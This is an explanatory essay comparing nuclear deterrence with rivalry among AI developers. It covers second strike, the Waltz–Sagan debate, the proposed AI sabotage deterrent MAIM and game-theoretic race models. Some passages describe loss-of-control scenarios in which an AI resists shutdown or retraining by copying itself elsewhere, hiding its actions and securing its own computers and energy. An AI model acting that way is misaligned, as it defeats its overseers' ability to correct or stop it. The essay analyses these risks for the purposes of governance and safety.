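# Nuclear-armed states and competing AI developers: does restraint under a shared danger carry over?

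## What is the nuclear record, and why is it applied to AI developers?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of them are bitter rivals, but none has used one in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A common explanation for their restraint is that a nuclear war would ruin all of them, including whoever started it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people now apply the same reasoning to AI developers, meaning the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. These developers are also rivals, and some of what they might build could harm them along with everyone else. A catastrophe that would harm every competitor, including the one who caused it, is a shared downside. If a shared downside restrained nuclear-armed states, it may also restrain AI developers. Whether that follows depends on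 what the nuclear-armed states did and why.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

The United States exploded the first nuclear device in July 1945, a month before it bombed Japan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, it hoped to keep a monopoly, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The table shows when each state first tested and how many tests it has conducted, using data from the same organisation's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

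| State | First test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 715 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 45 |
| France | 1960 | 210 |
| China | 1964 | 45 |
| Israel | none declared; weapons from about 1967 | – |
| India | 1974 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 2 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 6 |

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The date of 1967 comes from the Wikipedia article *List of states with nuclear weapons*. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the CIA had told President Johnson of the Israeli weapons by 1968, which is consistent with that date.

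The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Russia and the United States have almost 86 per cent of them. More than 2,000 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. All nine states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. New START, the treaty that had limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

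### Deterrence, second strike and mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to respond with unacceptable harm. Waltz contrasts it with defence, which works by making an attack fail. A state that relies purely on deterrence may have no defence at all. It tells the attacker, in effect, that the attack might succeed but would still bring the attacker more harm than gain.

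A threat to retaliate is empty if an attacker can destroy the victim's weapons first. Nuclear planners therefore care a great deal about the second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by burying missiles, keeping bombers on alert and hiding submarines at sea. In his 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", Robert McNamara, then the American secretary of defence, said the United States had 1,000 underground missile launchers, 41 submarines carrying another 656, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he said 400 of these would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He added that the other side also had to believe that the United States had both the weapons and the will to use them.

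Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when two states each have a secure second strike, meaning each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Starting a nuclear war is then close to suicide. Both states share this danger, but an attacker is destroyed only if the victim, or whoever commands the victim's surviving forces, retaliates.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of the weapons

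Waltz argued that more nuclear states can mean more caution. He thought wars often begin because leaders misjudge their chances, and that leaders take more risks when they expect even a defeat to bring limited suffering. In his view, nuclear weapons remove both conditions. Leaders can see without closely estimating the opposing forces that a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities, and no gain is worth that. Because warheads are small and easy to hide, a poor state can preserve enough of them to retaliate after an attack as well as a rich one can. Waltz saw no reason to think new nuclear states would be more reckless than the old ones, and concluded that their slow increase was more to be welcomed than feared. He did not recommend a rapid increase, since states need time to learn to live with the weapons.

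The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the people and organisations handling the weapons do not behave like a single rational state. *More Will Be Worse*, a revision of a 1994 article, lists three conditions for stable deterrence: no state attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons, both sides build forces that can survive an attack, and nobody fires a weapon by accident or without authority. Sagan argues that military organisations are poorly suited to meeting these conditions because they follow fixed routines, protect their budgets and attend to narrow tasks. He tests this on the United States, a hard case for his theory because its armed forces are professional and under firm civilian control. Even there, senior officers urged preventive war on the Soviet Union under both Truman and Eisenhower. In the mid-1950s the bomber command planned to send its aircraft to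 overseas bases in a crisis, though a surprise attack could have destroyed those bases. The navy's leaders resisted the missile submarines that became the safest part of the arsenal. Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice that two states completed once.

Waltz and Sagan could each claim some of this evidence. Presidents turned down preventive war, and civilians eventually forced the changes to the bases and submarines, so the American system did meet the conditions in the end. Sagan himself says that his documents do not show the United States coming close to launching a preventive war. But they do undermine the assumption that a state with an obvious interest in safety will act on it without a struggle inside its own government. Their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, sets out both cases, and the dispute has never quite ended.

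### Building, use and accidents

Restraint means declining to take a step that brings an advantage but risks catastrophe. States could show restraint by not building nuclear weapons, not using them, or not keeping them in ways that invited accidents. The record differs for each, and people who cite nuclear history as a lesson in restraint usually have only one of them in mind.

The main rivals showed very little restraint in building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a bomb in response to the American one, China and then India followed, and Pakistan responded to India. By 1968 the American and Soviet stockpiles numbered in the tens of thousands. Some states did reverse course. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Sweden, Brazil, Argentina and others abandoned their programmes. But fear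 of a shared catastrophe is rarely the best explanation for these cases. Waltz notes that many countries felt fairly secure without the bomb, and that many South Korean officials thought they would lose more in American support than they would gain by building one. Technical barriers also limited the number of nuclear-armed states. The danger nuclear weapons posed to everyone did not keep determined rivals from acquiring them.

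The record of not using nuclear weapons in war is as good as people say. Some thirty years after his first paper, Waltz claimed in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another, citing India and Pakistan as an example. In May 2025 the two countries fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Waltz's claim is therefore wrong, but the narrower claim that nuclear-armed states do not use these weapons against each other still holds, since neither side used one. Leaders also still profess restraint. *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?* (Cabello, 2026) reports that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin restated at a meeting that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable. This part of the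 record supports the modest conclusion that leaders will avoid a deliberate attack when they can see that a terrible reply is probable.

Deterrence works by influencing decisions, so it does not prevent accidents. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs have crashed, and warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, though historians disagree about how close these incidents came to disaster and how much luck was involved. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn (2026) rightly argues that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but that one could still begin through miscalculation, unauthorised use, false information or accident. This part of the record shows that a strong wish to avoid catastrophe does not make dangerous equipment safe.

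Which of these lessons someone applies to AI matters a good deal, because a developer can cause harm by training or releasing a dangerous system, without attacking anyone. That step looks more like building a weapon, or operating one carelessly, than firing one.

### The inference to AI developers

The argument from nuclear history, in its simplest form, runs as follows.

1. Nuclear-armed rivals held back from using their weapons because each of them would have suffered in the resulting catastrophe.
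2. AI developers would also suffer from a catastrophe that one of them caused.
3. So AI developers will hold back from steps that risk such a catastrophe.

The second premise rests mostly on the possibility of loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting it towards the outputs they want, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and then test the result. Training can leave a model with aims that match the developers' during the tests but differ from them in other settings. Being switched off or retrained would interfere with those aims, so a model that plans well and has access to money, computers and the internet might try to prevent this, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or concealing what it does.

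Such a system would have no particular reason to spare its developer. It would start out on the developer's own computers, close to the developer's code and accounts, and the staff and shareholders live in the same world as everyone else. In the worst case, where AI systems kill most people or permanently take power from them, owning the company that built them would be worth nothing. The premise that the danger is shared is weaker for smaller disasters, because a developer might survive one quite comfortably while other people suffered most of the damage.

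Some people who find the inference persuasive also expect developers to learn from warning shots, which are serious but survivable accidents that reveal a larger danger. They think that pressing on through a series of worsening warning shots would be as strange as if the United States and the Soviet Union had used nuclear weapons in every war of the 1950s where doing so promised a temporary advantage. The comparison is reasonable for deliberate recklessness in the face of plain evidence. It is weaker if the first serious accident is not survivable, or if developers interpret the warnings differently.

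The first premise attributes nuclear restraint to fear of a common ruin, but that fear was only ever part of the explanation. In 1950, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, an American policy paper, NSC-68, argued against a preventive nuclear attack. Its reasons, as Sagan reports them, were that the attack would not force Moscow to surrender, that many Americans would find it repugnant, and that it would damage relations with allies. Four years later Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok. None of these objections depends on Soviet retaliation against American cities. Fear of a common ruin became more important as the Soviet arsenal grew, but an argument that applies only this fear to AI may omit other things that made the restraint work.

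### Who draws on the comparison, and for what

Leading figures in the AI industry often use the nuclear analogy, and in October 2026 LaRoche and Panda discussed why in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of a nuclear policy podcast. Scholars use it too, and the best guide to their work is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups.

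One group of researchers studies the early years of nuclear technology. Toby Ord, for example, looks at how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project, and infers that a leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work. Others examine the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

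Works on security strategy borrow the logic of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance because each could attack the infrastructure the others need. A third group of works looks to international institutions as models, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Several proposals in this group would control advanced computer chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. The remaining works deal with domestic regulation and draw on the rules for nuclear power stations: liability, incident reporting, and a duty on the operator to show that risks stay below a set level.

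Very few of these writers predict that AI developers will restrain themselves. Most turn to nuclear history because they think somebody must arrange the restraint, through inspections, threats or law. However, Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations, which would rule out a writer who simply expected developers to be sensible. The review therefore shows how governance researchers use the comparison, but not how common the optimistic version is among other people.

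Critics say nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead the research, the technology changes quickly, and people do not agree about its risks as they did about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can still be useful. Nuclear strategy has terms precise enough to describe how the two situations differ. Its failures are warnings, and it is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The radical proposals of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss ambitious ones today.

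That is a good reason to use the comparison as a source of ideas, but a much weaker reason to use it for prediction. We can expect AI developers to behave as nuclear-armed states did only if the two cases share whatever produced that behaviour. There are six differences to examine: AI developers have no equivalent of nuclear retaliation, their catastrophe would be an accident, newcomers can enter the field more easily, outsiders would find it harder to establish who caused the harm, developers disagree about how large the danger is, and they give up more by holding back.

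## What does the threat of retaliation do, and can AI rivals have it?

A state that fires a nuclear warhead at a rival's city does no damage to its own cities, and if nothing further happened it would have gained an advantage. Fallout and smoke from a very large attack might drift back over the attacker, but Cold War deterrence did not depend on that. The attacker suffers mainly if the other side decides to retaliate.

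The threat of nuclear retaliation can restrain an attacker only if the victim could still strike back after being hit. Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to do so when the United States bombed it in August 1945. The victim must also know whom to hit, and its leaders must choose to fire even though firing will not save any of their own people. The would-be attacker must foresee all of this and think retaliation likely enough to outweigh the gain from attacking.

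The expected loss from a dangerous step is p × D, where p is the chance of catastrophe and D is the loss it would bring. In a nuclear attack, p is roughly the chance that the victim retaliates, and the victim can raise it by protecting more of its weapons. But when an AI developer deploys a system that might escape its control, p depends on how the system behaves and how carefully the developer has built and tested it, so a rival cannot raise p by arming itself.

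### Shah's three conditions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in an August 2019 interview that the usual comparison with mutual assured destruction seemed wrong to him (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019). Nuclear deterrence needs a threat to hurt the other side, he argued, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt whoever caused it anyway. He expected the institutions developing AI to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, and he doubted that competition would push them to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. That expected caution was one reason for his very rough guess of a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about the long-term future.

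A reader of the transcript found this confusing. The whole idea of mutual assured destruction is that the destruction is mutual, so a catastrophe that also hits the side responsible looked like a similarity between the cases. Shah conceded that he had explained himself badly. He then proposed three conditions under which strategies of mutual destruction arise, warning that he had just made them up and that the literature probably had better ones:

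1. Two or more actors are in competition.
2. There is a technology that, if only one actor deploys it, leaves that actor as it was and destroys the other.
3. If both actors deploy the technology, it destroys both.

Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions. An AI system that escapes control does not meet the second, because it harms its own developer even if nobody else acts. The table shows who suffers in each case, with A and B as the two rivals.

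| Who deploys | Nuclear weapons | AI that escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | B | both |
| Only B | A | both |
| Both | both | both |
| Neither | neither | neither |

A secure second strike prevents the outcomes in the first two rows of the nuclear column, because if A fires, B will fire too, and both end up in the third row. With an uncontrolled AI, the first two rows are already as bad as the third.

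The reader was not persuaded that the second condition mattered much. The United States does not attack Russia because Russia would attack back, and an AI company would likewise not want to release a dangerous system because the system would destroy the company. The reader accepted that the second condition had mattered for the very first bomb, because its owner could use it safely. The developer of the first extremely dangerous AI would have no such safe period, so the fact that states built the bomb might be weak evidence that anyone would build such an AI.

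### When does evidence carry over?

Shah replied that the second condition is what makes rivals race. If AI had no uses and only put everyone in danger, neither side would want to deploy it, still for fear of destroying itself, but nobody would build it, so there would be nothing to worry about.

He then used the weather to make a more general point about evidence. Yesterday's rain is almost no guide to today's weather once we know that rain needs clouds and that yesterday's clouds have gone. In Shah's view, the second condition caused the nuclear race, and the race led to strategies of mutual destruction. If that condition is absent for AI accidents, the nuclear strategies are very little evidence that AI developers will do anything similar.

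The reader thought one lesson survived: states will sometimes run grave risks, to themselves and others, for strategic reasons. Shah agreed with this as stated, but suspected that the second condition held in most such cases. They eventually agreed that an AI race, if it started, might go wrong in ways familiar from nuclear history, but that the nuclear race is little or no evidence that an AI race will start. The reader added that this is a reason for optimism only as long as people avoid a race, and Shah agreed.

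Both of them were discussing a gloomy inference from the nuclear arms race to an AI race, but Shah's rule counts equally against the hopeful inference from nuclear restraint to AI restraint. If the fear of retaliation was a main cause of the non-use of nuclear weapons, and AI accidents involve no retaliation, then eight decades of non-use are weak evidence about AI developers. Someone might still expect, as Shah did, that developers will be careful because they fear their own systems. The nuclear record would give that expectation little support, so it would have to rest on evidence about developers and their systems.

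How much of the nuclear record applies to AI accidents depends on how we describe what restrained nuclear leaders. It may have been a rival's threat, which is missing from AI accidents, or the knowledge that a particular act would probably ruin them, which could restrain an AI developer too. Leaders who fear ruin have little reason to care who inflicts it. But retaliation made ruin both obvious and probable. Waltz argued that nuclear leaders were cautious because they could see the danger without estimating it carefully. A developer with a new AI system does have to estimate the danger carefully, and may conclude that it is small. The nuclear record therefore supports only the narrow prediction that developers will not knowingly deploy a system they expect to destroy them, which few people who worry about AI accidents would dispute.

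Shah's claim that the second condition fails also has a gap. The condition does fail if a system escapes control, but developers are deciding whether to deploy a system that might escape or might work and bring its owner great wealth or power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state in sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival. If so, one side's success would come close to meeting the second condition, which would create a reason to race.

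Shah had partly answered this in the interview. He did not expect the first human-level AI to give anyone a decisive advantage, and thought the balance of power would shift gradually, with no point at which one side could say it had won. Even if the winner took everything, he thought, people would still consider safety, because extinction would be worse than losing. Researchers can use formal models of a race to test how much caution the fear of extinction produces. In 2025, opinions differed on whether a race had begun. Hendrycks and colleagues described several corporate projects aiming at superintelligence and a bitter race among governments. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disputed this sort of view. They argued that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries,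 and that many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. They concluded that rivals had not yet begun to race, and that treating a race as inevitable might start one.

### What is lost without retaliation, and what is gained

The absence of retaliation is an advantage in one respect. McNamara knew that a nuclear threat depends on the victim's weapons surviving an attack and on the attacker believing that the victim will use them. An AI system that escapes control would harm its developer whether or not any rival was armed, determined or even aware of what had happened. A developer who understands this danger therefore cannot hope to escape it because a rival is unwilling to retaliate.

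But retaliation also gave each nuclear state some power over the other's decisions. Each could increase the harm an attacker would suffer, even if the attacker's leaders were reckless or thought highly of their own plans. A cautious AI developer has no such power over a careless one. If the careless developer believes its system is safe, the shared danger gives it no reason to stop, and its rivals cannot add a penalty that would. They may then suffer from a mistake they had no way to influence. The lack of this threat weakens the inference from nuclear history but does not reverse it, because developers who do believe in the danger have a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation.

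Threats would also be of little use once a system had escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence needs an adversary who notices threats, weighs the costs and changes course. Sanctions, lawsuits or even military force might not work against an AI that could copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. That may be too pessimistic for some systems, since an AI that wanted to survive would have something to lose. But a threat works only if the side making it can carry it out, and people who have lost control of an AI may be unable to.

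### Building and using

A state can build a nuclear weapon and leave it in a silo for decades. The weapon does nothing until someone launches it, and launch procedures are deliberately difficult. Deterrence discouraged only the launch, which is why states could show restraint in using nuclear weapons even while they raced to build them. If building a dangerous AI were enough to release the danger, deterrence would have no later step to discourage, and only the arms race would carry over from nuclear history.

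As stated, the argument is too strong. A trained model is a set of numbers in a file and, like a warhead in storage, does nothing until someone uses it. Developers can also train a model without releasing it to the public. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November.

A developer that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally. It has to run the model to find out what it can do, and a model that is too risky to sell may still be very useful to the staff. The most worrying case that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could happen entirely inside a developer's own data centres, without any customers. They imagine a developer with one AI that does excellent research at about a hundred times human speed. The developer makes 10,000 copies and sets them to designing the next generation of AI with little supervision. Even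 if this only made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an intelligence recursion, and think that with existing safeguards a full-speed attempt would very probably end in loss of control.

For AI, then, the dangerous step lies somewhere between creating the file and selling access to it, and depends on what the developer lets the model do. Whether a developer can approach that step safely depends on how quickly the systems improve. Shah was optimistic largely because he expected gradual progress, in which AI systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would fix the problems. He said that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he might put the chance of doom at 70 per cent or more, though he had little confidence in the figure. If progress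 is gradual, a developer can run a model under guard, learn from it and stop, but after a sudden jump the test itself might cause the accident. In either case, the key decision comes earlier than a missile launch and looks much more like ordinary work.

### A deterrent made of sabotage

If AI accidents carry no threat of retaliation, states might make threats of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a state trying to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it could dominate them if it succeeds and would put everyone at risk if it lost control. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished. Since each state can expect the others to sabotage such a project, none should attempt an all-out bid for dominance.

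The means of sabotage form a ladder:

- Spies first find out what a rival is doing.
- Insiders or hackers then quietly damage its training data, its chips or the model itself. A poor result might look like bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable anyway.
- The next step is an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
- Missiles could follow, and after them threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

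Hendrycks and colleagues think large projects cannot escape these dangers for now. Nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that states are already in this situation, whether or not they realise it.

They also recommend ways to keep the standoff stable. States should explain which acts would provoke which response, put data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and allow some inspection. They should also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is meant to give states time, perhaps some years, to set up better ways of checking on one another.

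This threat would let a cautious state punish a rival for recklessness, which it otherwise could not do. But the proposal is about states, and two companies in the same country can hardly threaten each other's power stations. A foreign government that wanted to slow one of them might have to threaten both. Rivalry between companies under one government would still need some other restraint, such as law.

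### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation so likely. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who is responsible. The victim's own weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. Owners of nuclear weapons do not easily lose control of them, and both sides understand all this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage lacks some of these features, and they doubt that it has the rest.

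Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that much of this criticism does not apply because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state disables a project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, so it does not need proof of who struck first or forces that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

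That is a fair reply about second strikes, but it means nuclear history supports the proposal much less than it seemed to. The encouraging part of the nuclear record is that states did not use the weapons on each other once both could retaliate. MAIM relies on threats to attack a rival while it is still building its AI, which Sagan's first condition for stable deterrence rules out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China still got the bomb.

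Some objections remain even if we treat the scheme as prevention. One is that AI development has no obvious line to cross. A missile launch is a single event, while AI improves gradually, so a developer can always take another step that seems too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line. David Abecassis, speaking only for himself in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that this is about as late as anyone could act. Models already help with AI research, and their contribution will probably grow smoothly. A general improvement in models' programming ability would also bring the line closer, even if no one were aiming for it.

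Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to interfere. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. The example is weaker support for deterrence in AI, because everyone would notice a grid collapse, while a rival would find it much harder to detect that a laboratory had handed over the last tenth of its research to machines. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see without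 inspections.

Sabotage may slow a rival's AI development without stopping it. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something spoils it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis also describes exercises in which players acted as the American and Chinese governments during an AI race. They often sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides carried on more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

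Threatening to delay a rival's AI project is a weak deterrent. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research organisation, and colleagues argue that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A state might as well proceed, then, whereas a nuclear attacker could lose cities it would have kept by doing nothing. To make pursuing an AI project worse than stopping it, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project itself, and Abecassis warns that this would be far more dangerous than threatening to spoil a training run.

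Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because repeated interference would slow the state's project and protecting it would use up money that could have gone into research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push developers towards safer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would persist whatever the consequences if it foresaw such a response. These benefits are plausible, and Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might not risk a huge investment on a project that others would probably disrupt. But the prospect of disruption is a much weaker deterrent than the near-certainty of destruction that discouraged nuclear attacks. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, accepted that poor visibility and uncertain results made it less stable than the nuclear deterrence it is modelled on.

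### The risk of escalation

A threat to sabotage a rival's data centres could fail because the threat of nuclear retaliation deters the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government thinking of disabling an American data centre would have to take that seriously, and might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Attacking data centres is also far outside normal behaviour, while training AI models is an ordinary commercial activity.

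The scheme could also fail more violently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at the leading projects to improve, partly because developers can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then wrongly conclude that a rival was training a dangerous system, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work, and fire on the building it suspected. The scheme would probably be temporary as well. Better chips and more efficient methods would eventually let developers train powerful models without a few enormous data centres, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target.

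Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They argue that states that fear domination will consider sabotage and war anyway, and that agreed procedures should make mistakes less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also treats an AI race as dangerous in itself, and argues that one would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that both racing and deterrence raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but say they cannot tell which raises it more. Their uncertainty seems right, since nobody has tried to run a system of AI deterrence between nuclear powers.

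The United States may adopt a policy that conflicts with MAIM, which requires American AI projects to remain exposed to sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. Under this strategy, the government would commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if someone stole a model or attacked AI infrastructure.

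## Does fear of a shared catastrophe slow a race?

An AI developer faces no threat of retaliation from rivals, so its main reason for caution is fear of its own accident. Shah expected that fear to be enough. But a developer that holds back may still be harmed by a rival's accident, in which case it has given up the prize without becoming any safer. Researchers who have modeled this problem mathematically disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would make developers more careful.

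### How the catastrophe cancels out

The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and hopes to win a prize worth V, while the other gets nothing. With probability p the system escapes control, and each of them suffers a loss D. On average, a developer can expect:

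- (1 − p)V − pD − I if it deploys first
- −pD if its rival does

Because both lines contain −pD, that term has no effect on which is larger. Deploying first is better whenever (1 − p)V is greater than I, which we can rewrite as

V > I / (1 − p).

The loss from a catastrophe, D, cancels out, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. If deploying costs 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a developer does better to race for any prize worth more than 1.25, however bad the catastrophe would be.

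Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack keeps what it has. Waiting pays 0 there, and p is the chance that retaliation comes. An attack is worthwhile only if (1 − p)V − pD − I is above zero, so the prize must satisfy

V > (I + pD) / (1 − p).

This threshold does rise with D. The table uses the same cost and the same 20 per cent chance in both cases.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Prize that justifies deploying AI | Prize that justifies a nuclear attack |
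|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 |

The nuclear formula also gives the smallest prize that would make deploying AI worthwhile in its own right, given the risk to the developer. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the suicide region. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 100, deploying first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and coming second is worth −20. The developer therefore deploys, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

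Tan's stated condition for this region to exist does not follow from his equations, because it depends on V and neither threshold does. If the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever pD is above zero, that is, whenever there is any chance of any shared loss. His broader point still holds, because a larger D raises the upper threshold without changing the lower one. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which rivals race towards an expected loss. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a popular version of the argument, with the conclusion that the logic of mutual assured destruction no longer applies.

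### What would the rival do?

The two thresholds differ because Tan makes different assumptions about what happens to a player who waits. An AI developer that waits gets −pD because its rival deploys anyway, while a nuclear state that waits gets 0 because its rival leaves it alone. If the AI rival also held back, the waiting developer would get 0 too, and the AI threshold would be the same as the nuclear one.

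Tan defends the assumption by saying he is studying a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may describe some races, but part of our question is whether AI developers are in one. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the situation should be called an "arms race", because even a selfish developer may not benefit from going fast.

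*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, develops this doubt in detail. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. People often describe the AI race this way, saying that each side would like everyone to stop but would build whether or not the other did. The post argues that the race is usually better described as a Stag Hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In this game, each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, but not otherwise.

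Which game developers are in depends on what one of them would do if it knew its rival would hold back. Leaving aside the cost of deploying, as the post does, building alone pays (1 − p)V − pD and holding back pays 0. Restraint is better when pD exceeds (1 − p)V, and rearranging this gives

p > V / (V + D).

The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma below this boundary and a Stag Hunt above it. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9V), the boundary is V/10V, or 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the boundary falls to 1 per cent. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had claimed that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. The boundary is that high only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good.

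The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, even though people usually give fear of losing as the reason for racing. This is because the boundary concerns what to do if the rival does not build, and a developer can lose only if its rival builds.

The ratio of D to V is harder to settle than the algebra. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats nine to one as conservative, because doom would mean permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. A reader objected that a powerful person who expects to die of old age, and hopes superintelligence would prevent it, might value winning almost as much as they fear doom. The author replied that few government leaders think this way but that heads of AI companies might. If so, companies could be in a Prisoner's Dilemma while their governments, using the same estimate of p, were in a Stag Hunt.

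### The nuclear standoff as a Stag Hunt

The same post applies its method to nuclear weapons, with invented numbers. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. A state therefore gains 1 if it builds alone, loses 2 if only its rival builds, and loses 1 if both build. Each state does better by building whatever its rival does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. That fits the historical record, in which the main rivals showed little restraint in building.

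Using the weapons is different, if we assume that each side can retaliate but that a first strike would destroy some of the other's forces. If its rival holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back and −2 by striking, because the rival will retaliate. If the rival is going to strike, the state gets −4 by striking as well and −5 by holding back. Each side therefore prefers to hold back if the other does and to strike if the other will, which makes this a Stag Hunt too. Each would prefer to hold back whatever the other did only if second-strike forces were perfectly secure.

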